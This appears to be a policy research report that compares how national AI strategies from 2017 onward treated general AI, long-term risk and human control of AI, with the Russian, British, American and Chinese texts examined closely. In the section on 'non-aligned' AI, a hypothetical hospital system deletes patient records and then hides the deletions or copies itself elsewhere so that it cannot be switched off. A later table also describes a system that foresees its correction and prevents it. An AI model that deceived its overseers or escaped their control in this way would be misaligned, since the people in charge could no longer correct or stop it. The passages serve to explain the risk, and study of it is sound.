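These summaries cannot establish that France never mentioned general AI, because a summary is likely to leave out a short passage in a definition. NordForsk's *National AI Strategies in the Nordic Countries*, an overview from a Nordic research funding body, describes the Danish and Norwegian strategies at some length without mentioning general AI, although both contain a passage on it. Checking France would require reading the whole speech and the research strategy.

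### Did the definitions narrow, inform or reassure?

The five passages fall into the following classes of mention. A "no" applies to the passages discussed above, not to the whole strategy.

| Country | Defines general AI | Calls it distant or out of scope | Makes it a research aim | Names a danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Distant | Yes, as a proposal | No |
| Germany | Yes, as "strong" AI | Out of scope | No | No |
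| Denmark | Yes, without the term | Both | Unclear | No |
| Malta | Yes | Both | No | Yes, but dismisses it |
| Norway | Yes | Distant, but within the definition | No | No |

Germany's passage is the best evidence that a definition can narrow a document's scope, because the government stated which kind of AI the strategy was for. Denmark also narrowed its strategy, but it explained that nobody knew whether or when human-level AI would arrive, and it expected to need other measures later. Norway's passage cannot have been meant to narrow the scope, since it widened it to include general AI.

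The Norwegian text seems intended mainly to inform readers. The ministry wanted to specify what AI means, and it corrected the likely misunderstandings that narrow AI must be weak and that progress on it must lead to general AI. India's primer seems to have the same purpose. NITI Aayog explained the terms one by one with everyday examples, and it is very unlikely to have meant to exclude general AI, since the same document later proposes research on it.

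Only Malta's passage is plainly meant to reassure, since the taskforce raised a frightening possibility and then gave reasons not to worry about it. The phrase "a long way off" might also calm an anxious reader of the Indian or Norwegian strategy, but neither passage mentions any cause for worry. Denmark's "when – or whether at all" is less comforting because it allows that human-level AI could come sooner than expected.

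The governments may simply have been following a convention. Introductions to AI in those years often began by distinguishing narrow from general AI, and the European expert group made the same distinction in the paper from which Norway and Malta took their definition of AI. NITI Aayog illustrated its version of the distinction with a figure from the consulting firm Accenture. But convention can't explain why governments then treated general AI so differently. Norway and Malta started from the same definition, yet one included general AI while the other called the danger from it a distraction.

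None of the five governments gave a year or a probability for general AI. India and Norway wrote that it was "a long way" off, Malta placed it in the "distant future", and Denmark wrote that it would come in the long term, if at all. None of the four cited a forecast. These phrases are weak evidence of what officials had concluded about timing.

A keyword search would have given a misleading picture of this group. The English terms suggested earlier find the Indian and Norwegian passages, although a text-analysis study from Athens later missed both. They find the Maltese passage only because it includes the word "existential". A search for "strong AI" misses the German passage because a quotation mark separates the two words, and the Danish passage contains none of the terms.

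## Which strategies named a danger from general AI?

Russia in 2019 and Britain in 2021 named a danger from general AI and, unlike Malta, did not dismiss it. Russia gave the danger one vague sentence and also made building general AI a research aim. Britain promised to assess the long-term risk and to study how to prevent catastrophes, but its first progress report mentioned neither promise. A 2019 American research plan also has a passage on the safety of much more capable systems. Strategies not checked for this report may contain similar passages.

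### Russia's aim of building general AI

President Putin approved Russia's strategy, which runs to 2030, by Decree No. 490 on 10 October 2019. The English translation, the Russian government's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), refers to general AI in three of its 59 numbered paragraphs (5, 9 and 30).

In paragraph 5, the government counted "prospective artificial intelligence techniques" among AI technologies and defined them as methods for creating fundamentally new products. Some of these methods are meant to develop "artificial general intelligence, aka strong artificial intelligence". The examples include solving various problems autonomously, designing physical objects automatically and learning from very little data. Under these definitions, later promises to support "artificial intelligence technologies" also cover work on general AI,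 at least on paper.

The Russian government's original, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), uses the phrase "универсального (сильного) искусственного интеллекта", literally "universal (strong) artificial intelligence". "Strong" is therefore another name for general AI here, and the definition doesn't require consciousness. Searching the Russian text for the phrase "strong artificial intelligence" would fail because a bracket separates the words.

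The warning comes in paragraph 9. The government classed the machine learning of the time as weak AI, able to solve only highly specialized problems. It said general AI would think and interact as people do, handle many kinds of problem and cope when circumstances change. Creating it was a complex problem that would need natural science, engineering, social studies and the humanities. The government wrote that solving this problem might bring positive changes but also "negative consequences caused by the social and technological changes" that accompany the development of AI.

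The Russian government didn't name any of these consequences. It attributed them to changes in society and technology, not to anything the system itself did. Mass unemployment would fit this description well, but a machine that nobody could switch off would fit it only loosely. The sentence is a borderline case of naming a danger. It counts because it states that something could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that the government was thinking about extinction or loss of control.

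The Russian government warned more clearly of a different danger, which was that Russia would fall behind economically and technologically if it did not develop competitive AI (paragraph 18). It also complained that the few leaders of the world market were putting up barriers against everyone else (paragraph 16).

In paragraph 30, general AI becomes a goal. Basic research "must be aimed at" fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence", and the government listed these priorities:

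- simulating biological systems that make decisions, including collective ones such as a swarm of bees or an ant hill
- systems that teach themselves, and algorithms that adapt to new objectives
- systems that break a difficult task into parts by themselves and then find a solution

The priorities fit the goal because they include adapting to new objectives and breaking down unfamiliar tasks, which narrow AI could not do in 2019. The wording is also firmer than India's, since the Russian government wrote that basic research had to aim at general AI, while NITI Aayog offered it as one of seven topics that research centres could choose.

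### Did Russia fund or restrain the research?

The government promised support but no particular sum. Paragraph 31 requires continuing state support for basic research to aim at Russian leadership in "prospective" techniques, which by definition include those for general AI. Paragraph 55 lists funding sources for the whole strategy, including state budgets, state-owned companies and private investors. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that it was unclear whether anyone had secured these funds and called the measures of progress vague.

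Those measures had little to do with general AI. Russia's targets for 2024 were significantly more scientific articles and citations, more registered inventions and other results, and more applications in practical use. A laboratory improving speech recognition could have contributed to all of these. Later policies supplied funding and named the recipients, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2022), but the money was for AI as a whole and may not have paid for any work on general AI.

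The strategy contains some safeguards, though none is specific to general AI. An obligatory principle in paragraph 19 forbids using AI to harm people intentionally and requires preventing and minimizing "negative consequences", a phrase also used in paragraph 9. But the principle applies to the *use* of AI technologies, so a laboratory could try to build general AI without breaking it. Paragraph 25 goes further and calls for an "integrated security system" that covers the creation and development of AI as well as its use. The government did not explain what the system would consist of or who would run it.

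Paragraph 57 comes closest to responding to the warning. It requires research to forecast how AI will develop and the social and ethical aspects of its use, and officials must consider the results when making decisions. A forecast could have alerted the government to a danger from general AI, but the paragraph names no institution to do the research, and officials would not have had to stop anything.

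In paragraph 48 the government warned that "excessive regulation" might significantly slow AI's development and introduction. Overall, the strategy gave research on general AI much encouragement and almost no restraint. Officials did not necessarily think the danger trivial. They may have considered general AI so remote that safeguards could wait, but they did not write that either.

### The 2024 amendments to the Russian strategy

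Paragraph 59 requires the president to amend the strategy every three years, so the first revision was due in late 2022, but it came late. A legal database's copy of the Russian text, saved on 12 December 2022, still has the original paragraphs 5 and 9, so the warning was still in force near the end of 2022.

Putin signed the amendments on 15 February 2024, in Decree No. 124. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, they were around 40 pages long. The document refers to foreign restrictions on Russia's access to AI technologies and to shortages of computing power and skilled staff. It also sets new targets, such as raising the number of university graduates specializing in AI from 3,000 to 15,500 a year by 2030.

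DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) lists "strong artificial intelligence" and "large generative models" among several new definitions in the amended strategy. In November 2023, Putin had announced that the new edition would first of all provide for broader research on generative AI and large language models, according to Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*. Giving strong AI its own definition suggests that the government still cared about the subject. But the full amended text has not been checked, so it is unclear whether it keeps the aim of building general AI and the warning about its consequences.

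### How Britain came to mention general AI

Britain's strategy contains a much fuller passage, although British politicians had not shown steady interest in the subject. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that worries about catastrophic risks began to spread in Britain from around 2012, partly because of the progress of companies like DeepMind in London. Legislators and regulators were more concerned with bias and other problems of existing systems. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee wrote that it had discussed "superintelligent machines" but believed AI's real risks were "far more mundane".

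Boris Johnson, then prime minister, raised the subject again in a 2019 speech to the United Nations. He asked whether AI would mean helpful robots that care for the elderly or "pink-eyed terminators" that kill off the human race. Ritchie and colleagues note that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy.

In February 2021, UK ministers still had not decided whether to write a national AI strategy. In the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they said only that they were considering a proposal for one from the AI Council, an expert group that advises the government. The government published the strategy seven months later, in September 2021.

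### The British passages

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) discusses general AI in two passages. One is on pages 17 and 18, under the heading "The longer term". It opens cautiously because the promises of AI researchers have repeatedly remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. The government then wrote that general AI might seem like science fiction, but that concern about AI safety was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". The page links to a 2016 MIT Technology Review article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". Neither passage uses the word "existential" in its body text.

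The British government focused first on existing systems, but it took the "firm stance" that it was critical to watch the technology, "to take seriously the possibility of AGI" and to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It expected full general AI to transform almost every aspect of life, and other challenges to arrive much sooner. It concluded that Britain had a responsibility to look at both "the extreme risks that could be made real with AGI" and present-day misuse of AI.

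The other passage, headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", is on page 60, just before the list of actions that ends the chapter on governing AI. Its four paragraphs make these points:

1. The government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which would change Britain and the world in ways that nobody can foresee.
2. Some risks need attention immediately, including deepfakes (fake but realistic images, video or sound), misinformation from authoritarian regimes and attacks on consumers or critical infrastructure. As AI becomes more general and people use it in more areas, Britain needs protection from people who misuse it and from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself".
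3. The Office for AI, the team in charge of AI policy, will coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks accurately. This will include evaluating the technical expertise that the government has and the value of research infrastructure. The government will also try to monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly.
4. The government will support safe and ethical development. It will use its powers under the National Security and Investment Act against "a small number of potentially concerning actors". A resilience strategy will review the approach to emerging technologies, the Ministry of Defence will explain how it develops and uses AI, and a national research programme will support safety through its emphasis on AI theory. Central government will work with the security services to treat "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

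The second paragraph distinguishes the misuse of working AI, such as a criminal using it to attack a power station, from the damage an unsafe future system could do even if everyone who built and used it meant well. Russia's strategy contains nothing comparable.

### What "non-aligned" means

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what people want it to, and non-aligned if it pursues something else. A system can be non-aligned without malice or a technical fault, because it is hard for people to specify exactly what they want.

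Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could find ways to treat patients faster, but it could also delete the names of patients who had failed to answer a letter. If a narrow system deleted names, the staff would eventually notice and switch it off. General AI might foresee that they would object. Because it could not shorten the list once it was switched off, it would have a reason to hide the deletions or copy itself to another computer, even if it did not hate the staff and was not conscious.

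Non-alignment could thus cause loss of control and, if the system were powerful enough, existential risk. The British government didn't explain this reasoning in the body of the strategy, so a reader who didn't know the term could easily have missed how serious the first sentence on page 60 was.

The related phrase on page 17, a "human-aligned direction", is broader because it refers to the development of AI as a whole, not to the aims of one system. A surveillance system that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, but few people would say that it took AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction.

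### Actions 9 and 10

The chapter on governing AI ends with ten actions. Action 9 repeats the promise that the Office for AI would coordinate the assessment of long-term safety and risks. Action 10 is to work with leading researchers and the defence and security services to find out how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

Both actions are modest. The examples given for action 9 are preparations for an assessment, since the government would first find out whether it had people who could judge the risks. In action 10, the government promises to learn how to prevent catastrophes, which must come before preventing them but is much easier. Action 10 also doesn't mention general AI. Terrorists could cause a catastrophe by using a narrow system to design a virus, and only the passage above the list makes it likely that the government also had general AI in mind.

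The strategy's summary table, on pages 8 and 9, words the two promises differently and adds dates. Within six months, or by about March 2022, the government would increase its awareness of AI safety by setting up "horizon scanning functions", which search systematically for early signs of future problems. The work on catastrophic risks fell under "next 12 months and beyond", an open-ended period. The work's stated purpose was to find out what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". This is weaker than the "prevent" in action 10, because mitigating a risk can mean only reducing it.

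These are two of the 39 actions in the table. The government assigned them no funding in either the table or the list, and it named no one to lead the work on catastrophic risks.

### How readers received the passage in 2021

People who worried about existential risk were pleased and quoted the passages on general AI in online discussions. One said it was great that the government had explicitly put AI safety and catastrophic risks on its agenda.

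Another, more critical reader complained later in 2021 that governments had for years treated the problem of controlling AI only as a matter of national security. The reader called this "ludicrous" given the scale of the danger, since human extinction would not stop at a border. The reader considered the British sentence an improvement because it referred to changes for "the UK and the world", but thought the government still expressed its concern mainly in terms of national security. Someone replied that governments have huge budgets for national security, so anyone who wants a share for existential risk has to argue that it threatens the nation. The critic agreed that this was probably the most important reason for the focus on national security.

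The reply explains the wording but doesn't remove the problem. Security services are used to looking for enemies, and several measures on page 60 suit that task. The National Security and Investment Act, for example, lets ministers intervene when a buyer that might harm national security wants to acquire a British company. It would not help if a well-meaning British company built a non-aligned system by mistake. This was a realistic case, since DeepMind's founders had set out to build general AI. The government praised DeepMind in the strategy for predicting the shapes of proteins, but did not mention the company in either passage on general AI.

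The complaint is less fair when applied to action 9. The Office for AI was a civilian team, and an assessment of long-term safety, if anyone carried it out, could have covered accidents as well as enemies.

### What happened to the two actions by the end of 2022

The first official progress report, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), has the same title as the strategy with the addition "AI Action Plan". It dates from 18 July 2022, ten months after the strategy. Comparing it with the ten actions for governing AI gives this result:

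| Action of September 2021 | Progress reported in July 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. White Paper on regulating AI, due in early 2022 | Policy paper published; White Paper expected towards the end of the year |
| 2. Roadmap for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy | Published |
| 3. AI Standards Hub | Pilot announced |
| 4. Help to shape international rules | Work in the OECD, the Council of Europe, UNESCO and elsewhere |
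| 5. Research on trustworthy AI | An £8.5 million programme on AI ethics and regulation, which is a loose match |
| 6. Ministry of Defence's approach to AI | Published |
| 7. Transparency standard for algorithms in government | Published, with the first pilots complete |
| 8. New guidance on AI ethics and safety in the public sector | None |
| 9. Assess long-term safety and risks | None |
| 10. Learn how to prevent catastrophic risks | None |

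The report doesn't mention horizon scanning for AI safety either, although that was due about four months earlier. It does cover the National Security and Investment Act and the Ministry of Defence's policy, so it reports progress on measures for hostile buyers and military use but not on those for long-term risk. This gives some support to the complaint about national security.

The most likely explanation for the omissions is that by July 2022 there was little or nothing to report. They may have had nothing to do with the subject, since action 8, an uncontroversial update to a guide for civil servants, is missing too. The government may also have kept some work secret, especially if it involved the security services, but that would not explain the omission of action 9, which belonged to a civilian office and consisted partly of checking the government's own expertise.

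The policy paper of the same month also suggests that concern about general AI was mostly confined to page 60. As Ritchie and colleagues describe it, the government asked regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". General AI was hypothetical in 2022, so this advice would have led regulators to disregard it. The advice did not cancel the two actions, because they were never the regulators' job.

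The White Paper also missed its new date and came out in March 2023. The government's larger efforts on AI safety began that year too, after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject.

### The American research plan of 2019

NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from the office that coordinates federal computing research, updates a 2016 plan. It kept the original seven areas of research and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, according to MeriTalk's *National AI R&D Plan Update Introduces New Focus on Public-Private Collabs*. It also kept much of the 2016 text, including the passage on long-term safety, which therefore predates even Canada's strategy. That passage raises the possibility that AI systems will "eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", meaning they would make major changes to their own software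 without human programmers. It calls for research on how to check that such systems still follow their designers' goals, how to confine them during testing, how they could learn what people value, and how to preserve those values when the systems change themselves. When the government later asked for advice on another update, CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP on the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* urged "caution" in long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI.

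### Comparing the three texts

The table compares the passages on four points.

| | Russia, 2019 | Britain, 2021 | United States, 2019 (text from 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the danger? | Unnamed "negative consequences" | "Unforeseeable changes" for Britain and the world; catastrophic risks | Implied: systems that no longer follow their designers' goals |
| What causes it? | Social and technological changes that accompany AI | General AI whose aims differ from people's | Software that rewrites itself |
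| How likely or near is it? | It "may" happen; no date | A possibility to take seriously; no date | It may "eventually" become possible; no date |
| Who must do what? | Unnamed researchers must forecast AI's development and effects | The Office for AI must assess the risks; the government must study prevention with security, defence and research experts | Unnamed researchers must work on four technical problems |

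None of the three governments described what a disaster would look like. The most explicit sentence about extinction in the strategies discussed so far is a Stephen Hawking quotation in Malta's, which the Maltese taskforce included in order to reject it. Explicit language is therefore a poor measure of concern. The British passage is milder, but the government presented it as its own view and assigned work on it.

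The American text was the most precise about causes, which made it possible to propose specific research. If the problem is software that rewrites itself, researchers can look for values that survive the rewriting. Russia attributed the harm to social change, for which the obvious remedies are retraining and welfare, but these would do nothing about a system that resisted correction. Britain identified non-alignment as the cause but mostly proposed meetings and assessments within government. The research programme's "emphasis on AI theory" was the only measure on page 60 that might have funded work on alignment.

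The three governments were as vague about timing as those of India, Denmark, Malta and Norway. The British government gave a reason to doubt that general AI was near, noting that it had repeatedly been promised in 20 years' time. Malta's taskforce had used a similar point to argue that policymakers should not spend time on the subject. The British government agreed that present problems should come first, but concluded that someone should still monitor general AI.

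Britain was also the only one of the three to give a named public body a task concerning the danger. Russia's strategy has a government commission to coordinate the work, but its task is to carry out the whole strategy, including the aim of building general AI. The American passage lists research problems without assigning them to an agency. Under the five classes of mention, only Britain committed itself to act against a danger from general AI, and only Russia both named a danger and made general AI a research aim.

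The American passage would be difficult to classify. It describes what researchers should do but leaves readers to infer what might go wrong, so a strict rule would exclude it from the danger class. It is also easy to miss because its main text contains none of the English search terms suggested earlier. The nearest match is "AGI" in a footnote to the same chapter, but that is part of the title of an academic survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk", and titles of cited works don't count as mentions.

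## What did strategies mean when they spoke of keeping AI under human control?

China's plan of July 2017 calls for "controllable" AI three times, and Norway and Malta later asked for human oversight along the lines of European Union guidelines. Nearly all these passages concern a person's power to override one system or a state's power over the technology and its makers, not loss of control. The most likely exception is the odd phrase "robot alienation" in the Chinese plan. Japan's three strategies have not been checked in full.

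### Three meanings of control

Suppose a power company uses an AI system to balance its electricity grid. Keeping that system under control could mean three different things:

| Meaning | Who controls what | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Operator control | An engineer can override the system and run the grid by hand | The engineer trusts the system too much, or has no time to step in |
| State control | The government can decide who builds such systems, with which chips and under which rules | The company depends on a foreign supplier that ignores the government |
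| Humanity's control | People can still correct or stop a system that is more capable than they are | The system foresees the correction and prevents it |

This report counts only a failure of humanity's control over AI as loss of control, not a state's lack of control over it. A government could license and inspect every AI laboratory in the country and still be unable to stop a system that had copied itself to computers abroad. A country that imports all its AI has little state control over it, even if every user can switch the product off.

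Operator control and humanity's control are harder to separate, because an off switch serves both. A rule that an engineer must be able to switch off the grid software rests on the assumption that the software won't try to stop the engineer. A passage is about humanity's control only if the writer was considering systems that might try. Many demands for control are general enough to cover such systems even if nobody was thinking of them, so a broader reading is nearly always possible.

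### "Safe and controllable" in the Chinese plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. In the Chinese original, the word 可控 ("controllable") occurs three times:

- The opening survey warns that AI may change employment, disrupt law and social ethics, violate privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The State Council concluded that China must take the possible risks very seriously, look ahead to prevent them, and ensure that AI develops in a safe, reliable and controllable way.
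- The outline of the plan calls for China to lead in theory, hold the "commanding heights" in technology, and keep applications safe and controllable.
- The chapter on safeguards returns to looking ahead and preventing risks. The near-term focus is employment and the long-term focus is social ethics, and the aim is to keep AI's development within a safe and controllable range.

A related word, 管控 ("manage and control"), appears in the goal that China be able to assess and control AI safety by 2025.

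Two groups translated the State Council's plan into English differently. Four specialists on Chinese technology policy produced DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) translated the plan as *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

| Chinese | Literal meaning | DigiChina | FLIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全、可靠、可控发展 | safe/secure, reliable, controllable development | "safe, reliable, and controllable development" | The same |
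| 应用上安全可控 | safe/secure and controllable in application | "applications are secure and controllable" | "the application is safe and controllable" |
| 安全评估和管控能力 | ability to assess and control safety/security | "security assessment and control capabilities" | "safety assessment and control capabilities" |
| 前瞻预防与约束引导 | looking ahead to prevent, restraining and guiding | "forward-looking prevention and guidance on restraint" | "forward-looking prevention and restraint guidance" |

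The main difficulty is the word 安全 (*anquan*). *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) explains that it can mean either safety or security, and that Chinese writers use it for anything from cyberattacks to politically sensitive content. In English, "secure" suggests protection against hackers or foreign powers, while "safe" suggests that the system itself won't cause harm. The translator's choice between them therefore partly determines what kind of control English readers think the State Council meant.

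A reader in an online discussion of *China's Plan to Lead in AI*, an article about the plan, objected that DigiChina had used "security" throughout the passage on safeguards without considering the context. In the reader's own translation, AI development "remains safe and controllable". But that translation shortens the phrase about forward-looking prevention to "prevention, guidance, and regulation", dropping the idea of looking ahead. DigiChina translated the phrase as "forward-looking prevention" in the survey and "prospective prevention" in the safeguards.

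### Who was supposed to control what?

The passage on safeguards is mostly about state control. In the key clause, the State Council calls for "regulating" (规制) the development of AI, not the behaviour of a machine. The passage opens with AI's effects on national security and official secrets. It then proposes regulating AI by holding designers accountable, monitoring applications, testing and certifying products, and punishing companies that abuse data or violate privacy.

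Chinese leaders also used "controllable" this way elsewhere. Sheehan writes that for years they called for "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over the technology. Brookings' *China as a cyber great power* reports that Xi Jinping argued China should adopt foreign technology only if it was "controllable". An imported router could be uncontrollable in this sense even if its users can switch it off.

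China's next rules fit the same reading. Its first two sets of AI regulations covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and required companies to evaluate the safety or security of their algorithms. Sheehan reports that the regulations were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes control and growth as the two competing aims of Chinese AI policy since 2017, and control here again means state control of an industry.

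The demand for controllable applications is closer to operator control, since an application is a product in use. The plan's research topics include systems with a "human in the loop", such as software for cars that a person and a machine drive together.

The State Council probably did not have loss of control in mind. When it specified what it was looking ahead to, it listed jobs and social ethics, and a government worried about machines that nobody could stop would most likely have listed them too. There is still a reasonable case for a broader reading. The State Council wanted to control the whole development of AI, which would include systems far more capable than those of 2017. It also wanted to act before harm occurred, with supervision starting at the design of algorithms. Both principles are sensible for preventing loss of control, because it may be too late to act once a system can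 resist.

Later Chinese documents move a little closer to the idea of humanity as a whole controlling AI. In June 2019, China's national committee on AI governance made 安全可控 ("safe and controllable") one of eight principles for responsible AI. Under another principle, it called for continued research on the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future. In September 2021, the same committee issued ethical norms that include a demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that concern about the most advanced systems was entering Chinese policy. However, the rest of that norm is about ordinary operator control. It gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to halt a system's operation at any time.

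The committee may have had both ideas in mind. Its chair, Lan Xue, warned of human extinction in a 2023 paper he co-wrote. Wen Gao, a leading computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, argued in a co-written 2021 paper that an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" would by default be catastrophic. But these documents are principles, norms and research papers, so they don't count as mentions in a national strategy, and they cannot show what the State Council meant in 2017.

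### "Robot alienation"

One phrase in the plan, 机器人异化, may refer to humanity's control over AI. DigiChina translates it as "robot alienation" and does not explain it. It appears in the chapter on safeguards, where the State Council promised to take part in global AI governance and to strengthen research on major problems that all countries share, such as robot alienation and safety supervision.

异化 is the usual Chinese word for alienation in Karl Marx's sense, in which the things workers make gain power over them. Its two characters mean "different" and "transform". The reader who retranslated the passage on safeguards found few other uses of the whole phrase online and guessed that it meant robots developing "alien/unaligned values". Another participant in the discussion passed on a friend's suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

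The explanation about jobs fits the plan's concern with employment, but the State Council wrote about employment several times in plain language and did not need an obscure phrase for it. Retraining workers is also mainly a domestic task, while the phrase appears next to safety supervision in a sentence about global challenges. That context better fits a danger from the machines themselves. Even Marx's sense partly supports this reading, because it involves people coming under the power of something they made.

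The phrase probably refers to robots that act against their makers' intentions, which could mean anything from a factory robot that injures a worker to a system that nobody can stop. The State Council didn't define the term or describe any harm, so a careful reader would record it, with the Chinese wording, as a possible mention rather than a clear warning of loss of control.

### Did China set general AI as a goal in 2017?

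None of the plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 is general AI. For 2025, the State Council wanted breakthroughs in AI that can learn autonomously. For 2030, it wanted breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. "Hybrid" means combining people with machines, and "swarm" means many participants solving a problem together.

The usual term for general AI, 通用人工智能, occurs once, in a box of basic research topics. The last item in the first of the box's eight entries is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan 2026) translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories" and notes that it appears only in passing. DigiChina's translation is "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so searching it for "general AI" or "AGI" misses this item.

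Either reading could be right. 通用 means "for general use", and elsewhere in the plan the State Council applied it to chips, software and computing architectures. In this item it might even describe the mathematical models rather than the intelligence, giving "general-purpose mathematical models of AI". The item appears in a list of technical topics without definitions, so the context helps little.

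CSET nevertheless wrote that China announced in its 2017 plan that it intended to create general AI. As evidence that the intent was genuine, it cited scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022, many of them on technologies that could lead to general AI. The papers show what Chinese researchers were working on, but they don't establish that one item in a box in the plan was a national goal.

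The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* also argues that the plan made general AI a "core research target". It cites the item in the box and the aim of developing AI with "strong generalization capabilities". In machine learning, though, generalization usually means working well on data that the system did not see in training, which narrow systems such as spam filters must also do. The article also states that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, although it quotes that term from the plan.

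A sentence in the main text is better evidence of ambition. The State Council wanted hybrid intelligence whose learning and thinking "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". Hybrid intelligence includes a person by definition, and the related research topics concern cooperation between people and machines, so the sentence need not mean general AI or superintelligence, though it sounds that way when read alone. A doctor working with a diagnostic program might exceed the ability of any doctor alone, even if the program could only diagnose.

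At most, then, the plan makes general AI a research topic. India did the same a year later, but NITI Aayog defined the term, so there is less doubt about what it meant. Chinese leaders later became more explicit. Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the Politburo first promoted general AI in the published summary of an April 2023 meeting, which would not have been much of a change if general AI had already been a goal in 2017. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes the aim to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as quoted in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion whose participants again disagreed about the translation.

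The Chinese search terms suggested above do not work well on this plan. 强人工智能 ("strong AI") occurs more than ten times, but only as part of phrases such as 加强人工智能 ("strengthen AI"). 超级智能 ("superintelligence") occurs once, in a line about large-scale computing facilities, and 失控 ("loss of control") does not occur.

### Japan's strategies of 2017, 2019 and 2022

Japan published its Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy in March 2017, AI Strategy 2019 in June 2019 and AI Strategy 2022 in April 2022. None of the three has been checked, so it is not known whether they mention general AI. A search should include 汎用人工知能 ("general artificial intelligence") and 制御 ("control"). Like the Chinese 通用, 汎用 is ambiguous because it can also mean just "general-purpose".

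In July 2017, a conference of experts under Japan's communications ministry proposed draft guidelines for AI research that included a "principle of controllability". Developers were to test systems in closed environments first and consider whether people could monitor them, shut them down or disconnect them from networks. These measures describe control by a system's operators. The principle could also apply to a system that might try to escape, since isolated testing and disconnection would be sensible precautions there too. However, a faulty trading program would justify the same measures, and the guidelines are not a national strategy.

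Japan's AI Strategy 2019 builds on the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from March 2019. These warn against a society in which people depend too heavily on AI or in which someone uses AI to control human behaviour. The likely culprits in the second case are companies or officials, not AI systems themselves. Heavy dependence could also lead to loss of control if people gradually handed over so many decisions to AI that they could no longer take them back. But the principles present dependence as a threat to human dignity, which would exist even if people could switch off every system.

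### How European guidelines spread the language of oversight

In April 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of the seven requirements in it is "human agency and oversight". The group described three forms of oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision. The group considered this impossible or undesirable in many cases.
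- **Human-on-the-loop:** a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** a person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and can decide when and how to use it, or not to use it at all.

All three approaches mainly concern control by the operator, and a checklist in the guidelines includes a question about whether developers have provided a stop button. The human-in-command approach best supports a broader reading. If people can decide not to use a system because of what it might do to society, they can refuse a dangerous one before it can resist them.

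The expert group dealt with long-term concerns in a separate part of the guidelines. A footnote there lists general AI and superintelligence as examples that worry some people but that many others think unrealistic. So the group knew about the problem of more capable systems but did not present its oversight requirement as the solution.

In its strategy of January 2020, the Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation followed the guidelines closely. Its seven principles match the expert group's seven requirements in the same order, from "human autonomy and control" to accountability. Under the principle on control, automated decisions that significantly affect a person should include human oversight. This also resembles EU data protection law, which since 2018 has given people a right not to be subject to such decisions by a machine alone. The typical case would be an official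 checking a program's decision to refuse someone a benefit.

Norway's definition of AI includes general AI, so the principle could be read more broadly. But an official who checked decisions one by one would have little control over a system that could mislead them.

The second example is the ethics framework that accompanied Malta's 2019 strategy. It rests on the same four ethical principles as the European guidelines, beginning with human autonomy, and includes human agency among its practical requirements. The taskforce can hardly have written that requirement with very capable machines in mind, because it had dismissed the danger from them in the strategy itself. One could still argue that human agency is worth little unless people can also stop such machines.

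## How many strategies mentioned general AI, long-term risk or loss of control?

Of 11 national AI strategies checked, eight mention general AI, long-term risk or loss of control, two do not, and China's is ambiguous. Three name a danger, and only Britain's commits the government to acting on it. About 51 other strategies from 2017 to 2022 have not been checked, so the share of all strategies that mention at least one of these topics could be anywhere from 13% to 97%.

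### Has anyone published a count?

No study appears to have counted how many national AI strategies from 2017 to 2022 mentioned general AI, long-term risk or loss of control. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It examined official documents from 11 countries, the EU and several international organizations, and reported that general AI "is not addressed" in any of the countries' documents.

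This is wrong for at least three of the documents, because the Indian (2018), Russian (2019) and Norwegian (2020) strategies all mention general AI.

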